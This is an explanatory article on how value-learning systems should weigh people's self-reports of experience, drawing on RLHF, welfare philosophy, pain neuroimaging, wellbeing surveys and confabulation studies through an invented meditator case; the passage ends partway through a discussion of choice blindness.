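# How Much Weight Value Learning Should Give First-Person Reports of Experience

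## Value learning, welfare and reports of experience

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can infer what people value, or what is good for them, from data such as their choices, ratings and statements, and then act on it. Some of these data are reports of experience, meaning a person's own statements or ratings of what they feel, felt or are aware of. People have access to their own experience that nobody else has, but they still get these reports wrong, sometimes in ways they cannot detect. How much a learning system should trust the reports depends partly on how well people observe their own minds, which is a question for psychology, and partly on what makes a life go well, which is a question for philosophy.

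In an invented case, Ruth is fifty-eight and has meditated for two hours a day since her thirties. Her AI assistant can access her watch data and the app where she logs her meals. One evening she tells it that she is more deeply at peace than ever before, and asks it to stop reminding her to eat and go to bed. Over the past six weeks, her sleep has dropped from seven hours a night to under five, and the meals she logs have dropped from three a day to one. Current technology makes this set-up possible. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that users in the United States could connect Apple Health and medical records to the chatbot, and OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* lists sleep and activity patterns among the data they can share.

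Ruth may be as peaceful as she says, and her body may need less sleep than it did. Or she may be unwell and describing a kind of flatness in the words her tradition has taught her. She could also be both at peace and unwell, since people can feel calm while their health declines. The sleep record is consistent with all three explanations. Few people would want the assistant to take her word as final, or to ignore it and go by the watch, but it is hard to say how much each should count, and why.

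### How a machine learns what people value

The worry behind value learning predates today's chatbots. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wrote that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specifies, and that the specification might fit its makers' intentions poorly. *New report* announced a technical report in which Nate Soares discussed how one might build a system that learns what to value.

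de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, sets the task out formally. A person has a value function V, which gives each outcome a number for how that person would judge it on encountering it. The AI system forms an estimate, V′, and acts to make V′ as large as it can. Everything then hangs on how closely V′ matches V. His example of the difficulty is a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake, but the choice by itself fits both stories.

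Choices like Ben's are one input to value learning. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines several more explicit ones and gives a rule for learning from each. A rating is a number, from 1 to 10 in the paper's experiments, and the learner adjusts its predictions to minimise their squared difference from the ratings. A comparison records only which of two options is better. People can also demonstrate a good way of doing something, correct a poor one, or describe which features of a situation are good or bad.

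The rule for ratings takes them at face value, so if Ruth rates her evening nine, the target is nine. Metz and colleagues examined faulty ratings by adding random noise centred on zero to the ratings of simulated people. Such errors largely cancel out over enough ratings, but an error that everyone makes in the same direction stays in the average however many people the system asks. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may contain various biases, and they encourage studies with human subjects.

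Ordinary language is the messiest input. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people each played ten games in which one person taught the other by message. In 63% of the episodes the teacher evaluated how the learner was doing, in 34% the teacher described what was desirable, and in only 6% did the teacher give outright instructions. The teachers' job was to comment on play, but Ruth is talking about herself when she says that she is at peace. A learner needs a further assumption to infer from her report what it should do about her reminders.

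Developers of large language models rely heavily on comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Annotators look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score, until its scores fit the annotators' picks, and they use those scores to train the chatbot. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to picks:

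P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Suppose that in reply A the assistant congratulates Ruth and switches the reminders off, while in reply B it says it is glad and asks how she has been sleeping. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should pick A. Training uses the annotators' picks to estimate the gap between the scores. If 73 in 100 pick A, the estimated gap is about 1, and if 90 in 100 do, it is about 2.2. Scores of 12 and 11 would fit as well as 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference.

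A reward model of this kind therefore has no zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. A high score for reply A means that annotators tended to prefer replies like it. These annotators have never met Ruth, and their choices carry no information about whether she is well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, within a particular culture, and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

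### What a report is evidence of

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into three families, and Ruth's remark is evidence of something different under each. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so her report of peace, if accurate, is a report of welfare itself, at least for that evening. Even then the evidence is indirect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that no tool measures pleasure, so researchers use self-report as a proxy. Desire theories hold that welfare is getting what one wants. Ruth's peace counts to the extent that she wants it, and her other desires count too, including those about things outside her own head, such as living to see her grandchildren grow up. Objective list theories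 hold that some things, perhaps friendship and knowledge, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. Peace of mind may be on the list, but her report of it is at best indirect evidence about the other items. If health is also on the list, the watch's readings are better evidence about it than her remark is.

"Satisfaction" can mean either feeling satisfied or getting what one wants, so the two are easy to confuse. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, complains that happiness researchers routinely do so. A person's preferences are satisfied when the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she knows it, whereas feeling satisfied is a mental state she could be in while badly misinformed. Adler concludes that happiness surveys are poor evidence of satisfied preferences and are more plausibly treated as evidence about one aspect of welfare, the quality of people's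 mental states.

Asking people directly what they want avoids that confusion, but they may not understand their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a young orphan monk who has trained since early childhood and may now stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives, and he chooses to stay. He is sincere, but he might be better off as a gardener. Cases like his push desire theorists towards asking what a person would want if fully informed. A system that adopted this version of the theory could not treat even an honest statement of desire as conclusive.

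Designers who leave theories of welfare to philosophers tend to adopt one by accident. Angner (2010), in *Subjective well-being*, argues that researchers who measure welfare by people's subjective reports already presuppose a particular account of it, on which welfare is having the mental states one desires. An assistant that evaluated its own success by its users' mood ratings would rely on much the same account, even if its designers had never considered it.

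### Experienced utility and decision utility

Economists also distinguish feelings from wants. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally, but the other shocks him whenever he takes out the toast, and he gasps and snatches his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Anyone who recorded only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him. Memory loss this severe is rare, but there are several other reasons why choices alone are not enough.

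A learner that works from choices and comparisons estimates decision utility. A chatbot's reward model gives an estimate a step further removed from Ruth, because it is based on annotators' decisions about which reply reads better. Reports of experience are one of the few inputs that bear directly on experienced utility.

Kahneman and colleagues divide experienced utility further, according to when and how it is measured. Instant utility is the pleasure or distress a person reports in the moment. Remembered utility is the person's later verdict on a whole episode. Total utility is an observer's sum of the moments over time, so an hour of mild discomfort counts twice as much as half an hour of it. Predicted utility, a belief about how something will feel, is separate from these. The sum of Ruth's hourly ratings during a retreat could differ sharply from her verdict a month later, so a system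 meant to learn whether retreats are good for her has to choose which to estimate.

Kahneman and colleagues also argue that pleasure and distress have a natural neutral point, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", which people can recognise much as they recognise water that is neither hot nor cold. If they are right, reports can give a learner a zero point, which no number of pairwise comparisons can provide. The system could then distinguish a choice between two pleasant evenings from a choice between two miserable ones. They apply their analysis only where someone has already judged separately that experience is a relevant standard, and they do not claim that experience is the only thing that matters in a life.

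### Five kinds of report

Ruth talks with the assistant for another ten minutes and says five things, all drawing on her experience. She says them with equal assurance, but they require quite different abilities.

| Kind of report | Ruth's words | What she has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Present feeling | "I feel completely at peace." | Her state at this moment |
| Past feeling | "The retreat in March was the happiest week of my life." | How that week felt, and how other weeks felt |
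| Reasons | "I eat less because I've stopped craving things." | What caused a change in her behaviour |
| Reality or the self | "When the mind is quiet you see there's no self to be troubled." | Whether what an experience seems to show is true |
| The general good | "Everyone would be happier if they sat for two hours a day." | How meditation affects other people |

Strictly speaking, only Ruth's statements about present and past feelings are reports of experience. Her statement about eating is a causal explanation, and the remaining two are conclusions, one about the nature of minds and one about what is good for people. The table includes them all because people mix them in speech, so a system that learns from speech receives them together. "Since I saw through the self I've been at peace" combines a present feeling, a cause and a metaphysical claim. An assistant could reasonably believe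 that Ruth feels peaceful, doubt her account of why, and take no position on the self, so it would be wrong to trust every part of the sentence equally.

Mistakes about the different kinds of claim also affect different people. If the assistant wrongly accepts that Ruth is at peace, the mistake harms Ruth. If it wrongly accepts that two hours of sitting would make everyone happier, it may pass that advice on to other users.

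### From experience to estimate

Several steps lie between what Ruth feels and what the assistant ends up believing:

experience → attention → judgement → memory → wording or scale → the learner's estimate

This is only a working scheme, and the steps surely overlap in a real mind. It is useful for locating errors, because a fix for one step may not help with the next.

Ruth can report only what she notices. Someone who has spent decades letting bodily discomfort pass may have stopped noticing hunger, or may notice it sooner than most people do, and one cannot tell which by reasoning alone. She then has to classify what she notices. A slow, quiet state might be peace, exhaustion or numbness, and she has heard her teacher speak of peace far more often than of the other two. Psychologists use the term introspection for forming such judgements about one's own current or very recent mental states.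 If the question is about March, or about "lately", she also has to rely on memory. A rating that she gives on the spot largely avoids this, which Kahneman and colleagues see as the advantage of real-time measures.

Then she has to put the judgement into words or a number. "Deeply at peace" may be a considered description, or it may be what people in her meditation group say when someone asks how they are. Her nine out of ten depends on what she takes ten to mean. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that people from different cultures and backgrounds read questions and response scales differently, so they may report equivalent experiences differently. Ruth also wants the reminders to stop, which gives her a motive for answering as she does. A better scale might reduce some of these problems, but it wouldn't capture a feeling she never noticed.

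Her expectations and what her tradition has taught her can act at several points in the chain. They can steer her attention, supply the label, colour the memory and suggest the wording. They can also change the experience itself, in which case her report of peace is correct and there is nothing to discount. Her other statements involve a longer chain. To explain why she eats less, she needs a view about causes as well as feelings, and to say what a quiet mind reveals about the self, she has to infer how things are from how they seemed. She can get that inference wrong even if she has described the experience perfectly.

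In the last step, the system interprets the report. Two systems can receive the same words from Ruth and form different estimates of her state because they make different assumptions about how her words vary with it. Suppose she has answered nine every evening for a year, including the evening after her brother's funeral, and answers nine again tonight. A system that takes ratings at face value will record another excellent day. A system that tracks how she uses the scale will learn almost nothing from tonight's rating, and will have to use other evidence or ask her a different question.

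## Why behaviour and brain measures cannot replace reports

Neither Ruth's behaviour nor her brain activity can show how she feels without an assumption about what it means, and the most useful assumptions involve what people say. This is a problem for a designer who distrusts Ruth's reports and wants to leave them out. The assistant could use its long record of what she does, and perhaps one day brain data, without deciding how far to believe her, but it would still need such an assumption to learn how she feels.

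### Planner and reward

Suppose Ruth's knees ache through most of her second hour of meditation, but she sits through it every day. An observer might try to infer from her behaviour whether she is better off for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values it. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

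Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function, even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If sitting is worth 0.6 to Ruth and staying in bed is worth −0.2, a rational planner chooses the higher value, so she sits. She also sits if sitting is worth −0.6, bed is worth 0.2, and she has an anti-rational planner that always chooses the lower value. More observation doesn't help, because the two versions of Ruth book the same retreats and turn down the same dinner invitations.

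Here are four of the pairs that fit her record, with what each implies for an assistant that wants to help her.

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting, despite the pain | She picks the best option | Protect her two hours |
| Not to sit | She picks the worst option | Help her stop |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine | Nothing makes a difference |
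| To do exactly what she does | She takes the immediate reward | Leave everything as it is |

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the anti-rational Ruth is about as simple as the rational one. The accounts in the bottom two rows are among the simplest, because their programs need little more than a description of what she does. A realistic account of her would be longer, because it would have to specify where she is biased and how strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it, and they concede that someone could contrive a programming language in which the realistic account is shortest.

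Nobody would seriously believe that Ruth is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to the "normative assumptions" people share about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. A machine needs such assumptions too. A common choice is noisy rationality, which holds that people usually choose what is better for them but make random mistakes. It gives the same formula that links annotators' choices to reward scores. If Ruth sits on 29 mornings out of 30, the estimated gap in value between sitting and not sitting is the natural logarithm of 29, about 3.4. If she sits on 364 mornings out of 365, the gap grows to about 5.9. A compulsion would produce the same record, and a stronger compulsion would raise the estimate of how much she values sitting. Even a correct estimate of what she wants would not show how sitting feels, partly because people's choices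 can follow the pain they remember more closely than the pain they felt.

Ruth could clear up much of this in a sentence, by saying that it hurts and she would hate to give it up, or that she dreads it every morning and can't stop. But speech is also behaviour, so the proof covers it. One can imagine a Ruth whose planner makes her say the opposite of what she feels. Her words help only if the observer assumes that what people say about their experience is usually related to it.

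Assuming that Ruth's words are informative is still a better starting point than noisy rationality, because it lets a system find out whether she is miserable. A system that assumes she chooses well will interpret her sitting as good for her whatever happens. Learning from her words requires only the assumption that people who dread meditation are more likely to say so than people who love it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting a person's own account of their values and rationality, since people's answers shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions. That is a reason to treat her words as fallible evidence.

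### How researchers built a pain signature

Another way round the problem is to examine how a person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an invented poker player, Alice, who must call or fold against Bob. She may want to win the money or to seduce Bob by letting him win. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites, and she calls. An observer who could read her decision procedure might be able to tell which aim she had, because she would work out her odds from the cards and call if she would probably win the money, but judge Bob's manner and call if she would probably lose when trying to seduce him. But this works only if the observer knows that a quantity in the procedure stands for her chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the equivalent quantities in a human brain, so researchers have to find out which activity corresponds to which experience.

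Pain is the clearest example. In *Towards a Physiology-Based Measure of Pain*, Brown, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) write that self-report has long been the gold standard for assessing pain, and that earlier attempts to replace it with a physiological measure had failed. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) used machine learning to find a pattern of brain activity that tracks pain, which became known as the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS).

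They began with 20 healthy volunteers, whose forearms they heated while scanning their brains. Even the temperatures came from the volunteers' ratings. For each person, the researchers found the heat that he or she rated 1 on a nine-point scale, which was merely warm, and the heats rated 3, 5 and 7, which hurt. The averages ran from 41.0 °C to 47.1 °C. Each volunteer then went through twelve ten-second bursts at each level and rated them. A machine-learning method looked for the set of weights, one for each small block of brain tissue, that best predicted the ratings. To apply the signature to a new scan, one multiplies the activity x in each block by its weight w and adds up the results:

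NPS response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sum predicts the pain the person would report. To test it, Wager and colleagues left out one volunteer at a time, fitted the weights to the rest, and predicted the missing person's ratings. The predictions were off by 0.96 points on average and correlated with the ratings at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Researchers then ran harder tests of the finished signature on three more groups. Among 33 new volunteers on a different scanner, it correctly identified 93% of the painful conditions and wrongly flagged 7% of the painless ones. It also correlated more closely with reported pain (0.73) than with the temperature of the stimulus (0.65). Another group was 40 people who still felt rejected after a recent break-up. When the signature was used to compare two scans of the same person, one made during painful heat and one while the person looked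 at a photograph of the ex-partner, it identified the heat 95% of the time. It could not distinguish scans made while people looked at the ex-partner from scans made while they looked at a friend. In the last group, of 21 people, the opioid remifentanil cut the signature's response by 53% at its peak, whether or not they knew they were receiving it.

The NPS leaves out much of what people report. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, used it alongside a second measure, the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS). Researchers trained the SIIPS to predict the variation in pain ratings that remained after they removed what stimulus strength and the NPS accounted for. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* (2017), the two signatures together accounted for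 25.7% of the variation in single-trial ratings. The share rose to 89.4% when the researchers averaged over 25 trials, but they got that figure by grouping trials with similar ratings. An assistant estimating how much Ruth's knees hurt this morning would be closer to the single-trial case than to the averaged one.

### What a measure inherits from its anchor

An anchor is a measure with a known or assumed relation to the hidden quantity, which researchers use to calibrate other measures. The NPS is anchored to the volunteers' ratings. Those ratings are the reason for calling the pattern a pain signature, since blood flow in the brain does not by itself show that someone is in pain. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, make the same point about happiness. A researcher who claims to have found happiness in some part of the brain or the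 bloodstream must already have assumed that happiness ratings mean something.

The signature also takes over some of the ratings' errors. A simple model shows which ones:

rating = felt pain + bias + noise

A signature can be steadier than the individual ratings behind it but no less biased, because the noise largely cancels out and the bias stays, as happens when a system averages ratings directly. If all 20 volunteers wanted to seem tough and gave a 5 to pain that deserved a 7, the method would learn to produce a 5 from the brain activity that goes with a 7. The test on the person left out would not reveal the mistake, because that person would be understating too. A better scanner would not remove this shared bias, which is an error that all the reports from a group have in common.

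A recent dispute in consciousness research concerns such errors. *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'* (Sandberg and Overgaard, 2025) responds to an experiment in which Fahrenfort and colleagues punished participants with unpleasant sounds and loss of money. The punishments changed how clear an image had to be before participants rated it as clear. If researchers then look for brain activity that accompanies "clear" ratings, their results depend partly on where participants set that threshold.

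A signature inherits the biases of the people whose ratings trained it, and it is useful partly because Ruth may not share those biases. Her tradition may have taught her to call an aching knee "just sensation" and rate it a 1, while the volunteers whose ratings trained the NPS probably had no such habit. If she gave a low rating while the NPS response was strong, that would be a good reason to ask more questions, but it would not prove that she was in pain. Wager and colleagues developed the NPS by applying heat to healthy people's skin. They had not validated it for patients' pain, and they expected that pain in other parts of the body or from other causes might need its own signatures. They also say that the NPS could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain, which Ruth's pain might well have after decades of meditation.

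Researchers can train a brain measure of pain on behaviour instead of reports, but the result is a different measure. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) trained a brain signature to predict people's facial expressions during painful heat. Earlier pain signatures could not predict these expressions, and the new signature had little or no overlap with those for pain ratings. Facial expressions are not necessarily more objective than ratings, because people also use them to communicate and can suppress them. The scans alone cannot show whether the pattern for expressions or the pattern for ratings more closely tracks the pain people feel.

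More data will improve the brain measures. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six datasets covering 1,046 people and found that brain responses to laser heat, contact heat and pressure correlate with individuals' sensitivity to pain. Samples this large reduce the effect of noise, but they give researchers no way to discover that everyone in them uses the word "pain" slightly wrongly.

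### Could a brain measure outgrow its calibration?

Thermometers are the obvious counterexample. People could feel hot and cold long before they had instruments, and the first thermometers had to agree roughly with touch to be useful. Now nobody checks a thermometer by hand. If thermometers could stop depending on felt warmth, perhaps a brain signature of pain could stop depending on pain ratings.

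*Inventing temperature* (Chang, 2007) traces how scientists established that thermometers were reliable without relying on the thermometers themselves. It includes an old demonstration with three bowls of water. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The lukewarm water has only one temperature, so touch can't be the final test of temperature. If an instrument gives a single reading for that water and agrees with touch most of the time, we have some reason to use it to correct touch.

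Thermometers also disagreed with one another. NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* compare thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all marked to agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Nobody could look up the true temperature to see which was right. In *Discourse on measurement* (2025), Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues use thermometry as an example of how scientists resolve such difficulties gradually, by weighing theoretical, practical and empirical arguments against each other.

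The same gradual process has begun for pain. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) reports that the NPS responds more strongly when people feel more pain from an unchanged stimulus, so it doesn't track heat alone. The remifentanil result came from a known drug at a known dose. Philosophers disagree about how far this process can go. In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel disputes two arguments that scientists can never calibrate their methods for detecting consciousness, and concludes that there is nothing wrong with the way they do it. If that is right, scientists may come to trust brain measures over some reports, much as they trust a thermometer over a cold hand.

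Pain research lacks some of what made the thermometer independent, though, including a fixed point. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how scientists set the upper end of the scale. Boiling water was an unsteady reference, so they switched to saturated steam at standard atmospheric pressure, which they could reproduce without asking anyone how hot it felt. No laboratory can produce a pain that counts as a 7 independently of what people say about it. General anaesthesia comes close to supplying a zero, but doctors trust that zero partly because patients wake up and say they felt nothing.

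The other difference is that for welfare, the feeling itself is what matters, and this would remain true even if researchers found a fixed point. As thermometers improved, scientists stopped asking how warm things feel and studied temperature, a physical quantity with its own laws. A person with a fever can be right that she feels cold in a room that a thermometer correctly measures at 24 °C. But if researchers treated a pain signature as correct regardless of how people felt, it would no longer measure what they wanted it to measure. They can use the signature to correct particular reports only because it agrees with a great many others.

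### Do ratings of wellbeing measure anything?

If brain measures depend on ratings, it matters whether a rating such as "seven out of ten" carries real information or is a number people make up to please the interviewer. Kaiser and Oswald tested this with about 700,000 observations from three long-running surveys, covering Germany from 1984 to 2018, Britain from 1996 to 2020 and Australia from 2001 to 2020. The surveys ask the same people every year how satisfied they are with their home, partner (or, in Germany, family life), job and health. Kaiser and Oswald checked whether a person's rating in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going into hospital by the next.

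In all four areas and all three countries, people who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting, and those who rated theirs lower were more likely to quit. The pattern also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared the same people across years, which removes the effect of any fixed habit of rating high or low.

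They then compared the single rating with a group of facts about the person, including income, education, marital status and employment. The rating predicted better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though mostly by small margins. For moving house in Germany, the share of variation explained was 0.091 with the rating and 0.089 with the facts. The rating's clearest advantage was for British job changes, at 0.044 against 0.020, while the facts predicted better for moving house in Australia. Both sides of each comparison also included a separate baseline for each person, so none of these figures is the effect of the rating alone. Still, one made-up number predicted about as well as a list of facts that economists usually consider more solid.

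Pedersen and colleagues reject the conclusion that people therefore have a reliable inner scale for their feelings. They imagine a survey that asks how many Beach Boys records people have bought. The answers would predict arthritis and heart disease because the band's fans tend to be older, but nobody would call them a measure of health. Prediction alone does not show what a number measures. The objection is sound, though the example is a little unfair to Kaiser and Oswald, who adjusted for age and followed the same people over time. A more relevant alternative explanation is that some workers give their job a 3 because they have already decided to resign. The rating would then predict the resignation but reflect a plan more than a feeling.

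Kaiser and Oswald also treat leaving as an unambiguous sign of dissatisfaction, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An anti-rational worker who quits every job she loves would produce the same graphs if she also gave those jobs low ratings. The study can't rule out such workers, but it does show that ratings and actions fit together under one ordinary assumption, which would be a strange coincidence if the ratings were arbitrary.

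Another test is to ask the same people twice. In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2007) questioned 229 employed women in Texas on two Thursdays two weeks apart. The women rated their satisfaction with life, then divided the previous day into episodes and rated their feelings in each. Krueger and Schkade calculated net affect by subtracting negative feelings from positive ones and weighting the result by the length of each episode. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect, compared with 0.96 for household income.

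If errors are random and unrelated from one session to the next, this correlation has a simple meaning:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

On that reading, about 41% of the variation in the women's answers about life satisfaction was noise. The figure for net affect is harder to interpret, because a person's feelings can actually differ between two Wednesdays. Later studies give similar results. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (2014) found a test-retest reliability of about 0.67 for single questions and 0.80 for a five-question scale, asked an average of 27 days apart. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* (2025) cites 0.54 after four to seven weeks for a set of questions about recent emotions in the German survey that Kaiser and Oswald used.

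Averages over many people are much steadier. Krueger and Schkade calculated the mean net affect for each of 22 activities in both sessions, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.96. Working scored 2.07 in the first session and 2.02 in the second. Praying, worshipping and meditating, counted as one activity, scored 3.14 and 3.24. A system can therefore learn a lot about how an activity usually feels from noisy reports, even when one person's rating on one day provides fairly little information.

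But steady answers may be wrong. Krueger and Schkade point out that if people make similar errors both times, the correlation overstates how good the data are. Suppose that true feelings, people's lasting habits of overstating or understating them, and passing noise each contribute one unit of variance. The two sessions would correlate at 2/3, although only a third of the variation came from real differences in feeling. A shared bias is even harder to detect. If everyone in Ruth's meditation group adds two points to every rating, the correlation between sessions doesn't change.

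### Indispensable and fallible

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) describes a survey in which consciousness scientists preferred people's own reports to behavioural and neural measures as a check on what those people consciously perceive. Perez and Long add that such reports can be strong evidence without being infallible. The case for reports likewise applies to them as a class, which can be indispensable even if many individual reports are mistaken. Courts, for example, need witnesses to establish what happened in a closed room, even though witnesses get things wrong.

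So the assistant can't dismiss what Ruth says about her peace of mind by appealing to better evidence, because the other evidence depends on people like her having said how they felt. It also can't conclude that she is right tonight. Pain signatures and satisfaction surveys lend weight to what she says about how she feels, but not to her explanation that she eats less because she has stopped craving things.

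## Reports of reasons: confabulation and accurate self-knowledge

Ruth says that she eats less because she has stopped craving things. Even if the cravings have gone, she may be eating less for another reason, such as illness or meditating through the hour when she used to have lunch. The assistant needs to know the reason because it determines whether she should see a doctor or just have lunch later.

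In psychology, confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own mind or reasons. A person who confabulates may feel as sure as someone giving an accurate account. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people do this, and some of the recent evidence supports ordinary self-knowledge considerably more than the famous early experiments did.

### The stocking experiment

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when they gave their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

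In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and soon afterwards answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. The experimenters immediately asked the students to explain their answers. Some said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but it didn't occur to them that the pairs had influenced their answers.

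People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson's argument that these explanations were wrong relies on the students' reports of what they felt.

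Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for a reason consult a general theory of what causes what. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was good-looking and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's opinion.

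The readers' accounts correlated with the details' real effects at 0.94 for ratings of intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought her, and 0.11 for how flexible. The outsiders were about as accurate as the readers on each rating and gave very similar answers. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were using the same common knowledge. Under the strict standard they propose, a correct explanation counts as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

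These experiments have limits, and Nisbett and Wilson state several of them. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The four-to-one ratio describes the group, so nobody can tell from it which shoppers were influenced by position. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misidentify what introspection is supposed to reach. That could be right, since a shopper who says that the knit seemed finer may be accurately describing what went through her mind, even though the stocking's position led her to think it.

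### Contents and processes

Nisbett and Wilson are sceptical about people's knowledge of their mental processes, the steps that lead from a cause to a response. But they say people know a great deal about their mental contents, such as what they are attending to and currently sensing. They also say a person knows more than any observer about her emotions, evaluations and plans, and they think almost all psychologists and philosophers would agree. On this division, Ruth's "I feel completely at peace" is about a content, and her "because" is about a process. So the most quoted attack on introspection gives little reason to doubt her report of peace.

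Mental contents are easy to mistake for mental processes because they occur during those processes. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That thought did occur to him, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's name. Ruth may likewise remember thinking "I don't need this" as she closed the fridge. She can be right that she had the thought without knowing whether it stopped her eating or merely accompanied a loss of appetite.

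Nisbett and Wilson allow that people can know the contents of their minds, such as their feelings, but their own review includes an awkward exception. In one experiment, people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but didn't say that they were any less afraid. Showing that people make errors about their feelings takes separate evidence, because the stocking experiment tested only how people explained a choice.

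### Swapped faces

Showing that a particular person has confabulated takes a different design. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. Each participant did this with 15 pairs. In three of the rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the photograph they had just rejected.

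Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even on the most generous count, made after the researchers had interviewed everyone, they noticed no more than 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice and often go on to defend the option they rejected.

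Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had, so they can't have been the reasons for the original choice. Others plainly came from the original choice, as when a participant praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. When the researchers described the trick to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have spotted it.

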